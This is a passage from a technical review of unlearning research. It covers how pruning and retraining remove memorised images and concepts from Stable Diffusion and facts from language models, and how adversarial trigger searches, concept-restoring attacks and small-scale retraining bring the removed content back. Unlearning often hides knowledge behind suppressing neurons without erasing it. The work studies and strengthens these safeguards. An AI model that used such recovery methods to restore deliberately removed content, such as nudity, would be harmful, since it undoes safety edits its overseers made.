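Before any edit, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 98% of the memorised pictures when given their captions. As a control, which the tests of concept removal lack, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on pictures that the model had not memorised, and it produced almost no copies (0% in one test and 2% in another). A search about ten times as long could reproduce arbitrary pictures, so the result depends on the limit they set on search length, but within that limit the results for memorised and other pictures differed greatly. The edited models clearly still contained most of the memorised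 pictures.

### What the returned images say about localisation

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation is not local. For one picture, they started the search from 100 random points in the space of text inputs, and every search found an input that triggered the picture. These triggers were further apart than the starting points, and the internal activations they produced differed about as much as those for captions of different pictures.

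NeMo and the pruning method chose different weights when given different triggers for the same picture. With the pruning method, two selections for one picture had a Jaccard index below 0.6 in most layers. The selections still had a great deal in common, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an index of about 0.005. But selections for different pictures overlapped about as much, so the shared weights don't seem to belong to a particular picture. This fits the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues found, but makes it less likely that those weights store the pictures themselves.

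For NeMo, the index was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in every other layer. The high values are misleading because a layer where NeMo selects nothing counts as perfect agreement, and it selected nothing in three of the seven layers. Kowalczuk and colleagues also note that the two methods find weights at different depths. This is weaker evidence than the disagreement within each method. NeMo searches cross-attention layers and the pruning method searches feed-forward layers, so they could not have chosen the same weights.

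The results are strong evidence against the idea that a few neurons found from one caption store the picture, but they don't rule out a small set of weights elsewhere. If many triggers lead to the same picture, their effects might converge at a later point that neither method identified. When Kowalczuk and colleagues raised the pruning limit from 1% to 10% of the weights, the pictures disappeared, but image quality suffered badly. This suggests that the weights that produce these pictures also help produce others, or that the score selected many unnecessary weights.

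Training the whole model worked better. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for new triggers and trained the model to produce similar but different pictures in response. Other inputs then brought back only 2% of the memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0, without loss of image quality. They see this as support for changing the whole model, and report that the method failed with LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices. But LoRA limits the kind of change each matrix can undergo, not where in the network changes occur, so its failure doesn't show that training must reach every weight. Repeating the training only on weights selected by a mask, and again with a random mask of the same size, would test this.

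### From single images to concepts

Two differences between a memorised picture and a concept affect these results. A memorised picture has come back only if the model reproduces it almost exactly, whereas any of countless pictures would show that the concept of a parachute has come back. Removing a concept is harder in this respect, because there are more pictures to prevent. A model may also build a concept from parts it learned separately, but it can't plausibly rebuild a particular photograph that way, so the return of a concept is weaker evidence that the model still stored it.

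Methods that work on concepts also don't work reliably on memorised pictures. ESD, which removes concepts, left 98% of the memorised pictures recoverable. UnlearnDiffAtk, which often restores concepts, failed to restore memorised pictures after either pruning method. The rates in *Finding Dori* therefore can't be used to estimate how often concepts such as nudity or parachutes can be recovered.

The evidence for removing concepts has the same problem as the evidence for removing memorised pictures. In both cases, researchers used a few prompts to find weights, zeroed them and saw the output disappear for similar prompts. For memorised pictures, nearly complete recovery was still possible. The problem applies most directly to ConceptPrune, which uses the same kind of score in the same layers. Attacks on ConceptPrune brought back nudity and parachutes in 76% to 92% of attempts.

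### Neurons that suppress what a model still knows

Zeroing can leave part of a concept behind, but retraining can also teach a model to hide it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found signs of this in language models. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who trained a pruning mask for Stable Diffusion.) Their neurons are units with activations in the attention and feed-forward layers. They estimate a neuron's influence on a correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

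$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer. This is the same product as in CAD's score, with an activation in place of a weight. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value that it works against it.

Yang and colleagues computed these values before and after unlearning. If unlearning erases a fact, positive influence should shrink, but if it hides the fact, positive influence should remain while negative influence grows. With most of the methods they tested on Llama 3.2, negative influence grew more than positive influence fell. With gradient difference, a common method, some positive influence increased. The new negative influence appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, where it could cut the connection between the words of a question.

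The score's bias makes this finding more credible. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so all the scores tend to shrink when an answer becomes unlikely. That would make erasing look more common than hiding, but Yang and colleagues found the opposite. The score is only a first-order estimate, though, and they needed a separate test to show that the knowledge could return.

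For that test, they retrained each unlearned model on 10% of the forgotten facts and asked it about the rest. FaithUn has multiple-choice questions about celebrities, and TOFU has open-ended questions about fictional authors. The table gives accuracy for FaithUn and, for TOFU, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training on facts to retain. KLUE applies gradient difference to only 10% of the feed-forward neurons, which it selects for their link to the facts to be forgotten.

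| Method | FaithUn, Llama 3.2, after | FaithUn, Qwen 2.5, after | TOFU, Llama 3.2, before | TOFU, Llama 3.2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 52.6% | 19.5% | 48.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 27.8% | 19.3% | 45.4% |
| KLUE | 57.1% | 33.3% | 18.7% | 43.7% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 4.8% | 17.8% | 31.8% |

SSIUU is the method that Yang and colleagues propose. It adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever the negative influence changes between two training steps:

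$$\lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal I^-}\big(A_i^{(t-1)}-A_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal I^-$ contains the weights with negative influence at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, SSIUU uses weights instead of activations here, so each $A_i$ is a weight times its gradient, exactly as in CAD.

The FaithUn test includes only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, and each has three options, so new random guesses would score about 33%. KLUE's 57.1% on Llama is well above that, but its 33.3% on Qwen is not evidence of recovery. SSIUU's 4.8% does not prove that it erased the facts, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answers would score close to zero. The set of facts to forget has only about 33 questions, so one question can change a result by several points. On TOFU, where guessing helps much less, the unlearned answers came back with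 all four methods, but least with SSIUU.

Selecting neurons did not consistently protect against recovery. Unlearning with KLUE allowed more recovery than plain gradient difference on FaithUn with both models, and slightly less on TOFU. KLUE also adds a regularisation term, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting neurons. The result does agree with LACUNA, where methods that targeted particular parts of a language model mostly failed to find the weights that had learned the information.

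Retraining on harmless instructions brought back much less. On Llama, no method exceeded 34% on FaithUn, about what guessing would give. On Qwen, gradient ascent reached 63.6%, so users can sometimes restore the forgotten facts by accident.

The same before-and-after comparison is possible in an image generator. After SalUn or TRuST removes parachutes, researchers could recompute CAD's scores for "parachute" and check whether the positive ones have shrunk or the negative ones have grown. The test would be useful because experiments with CAD showed that strengthening the negative weights alone can hide an object.
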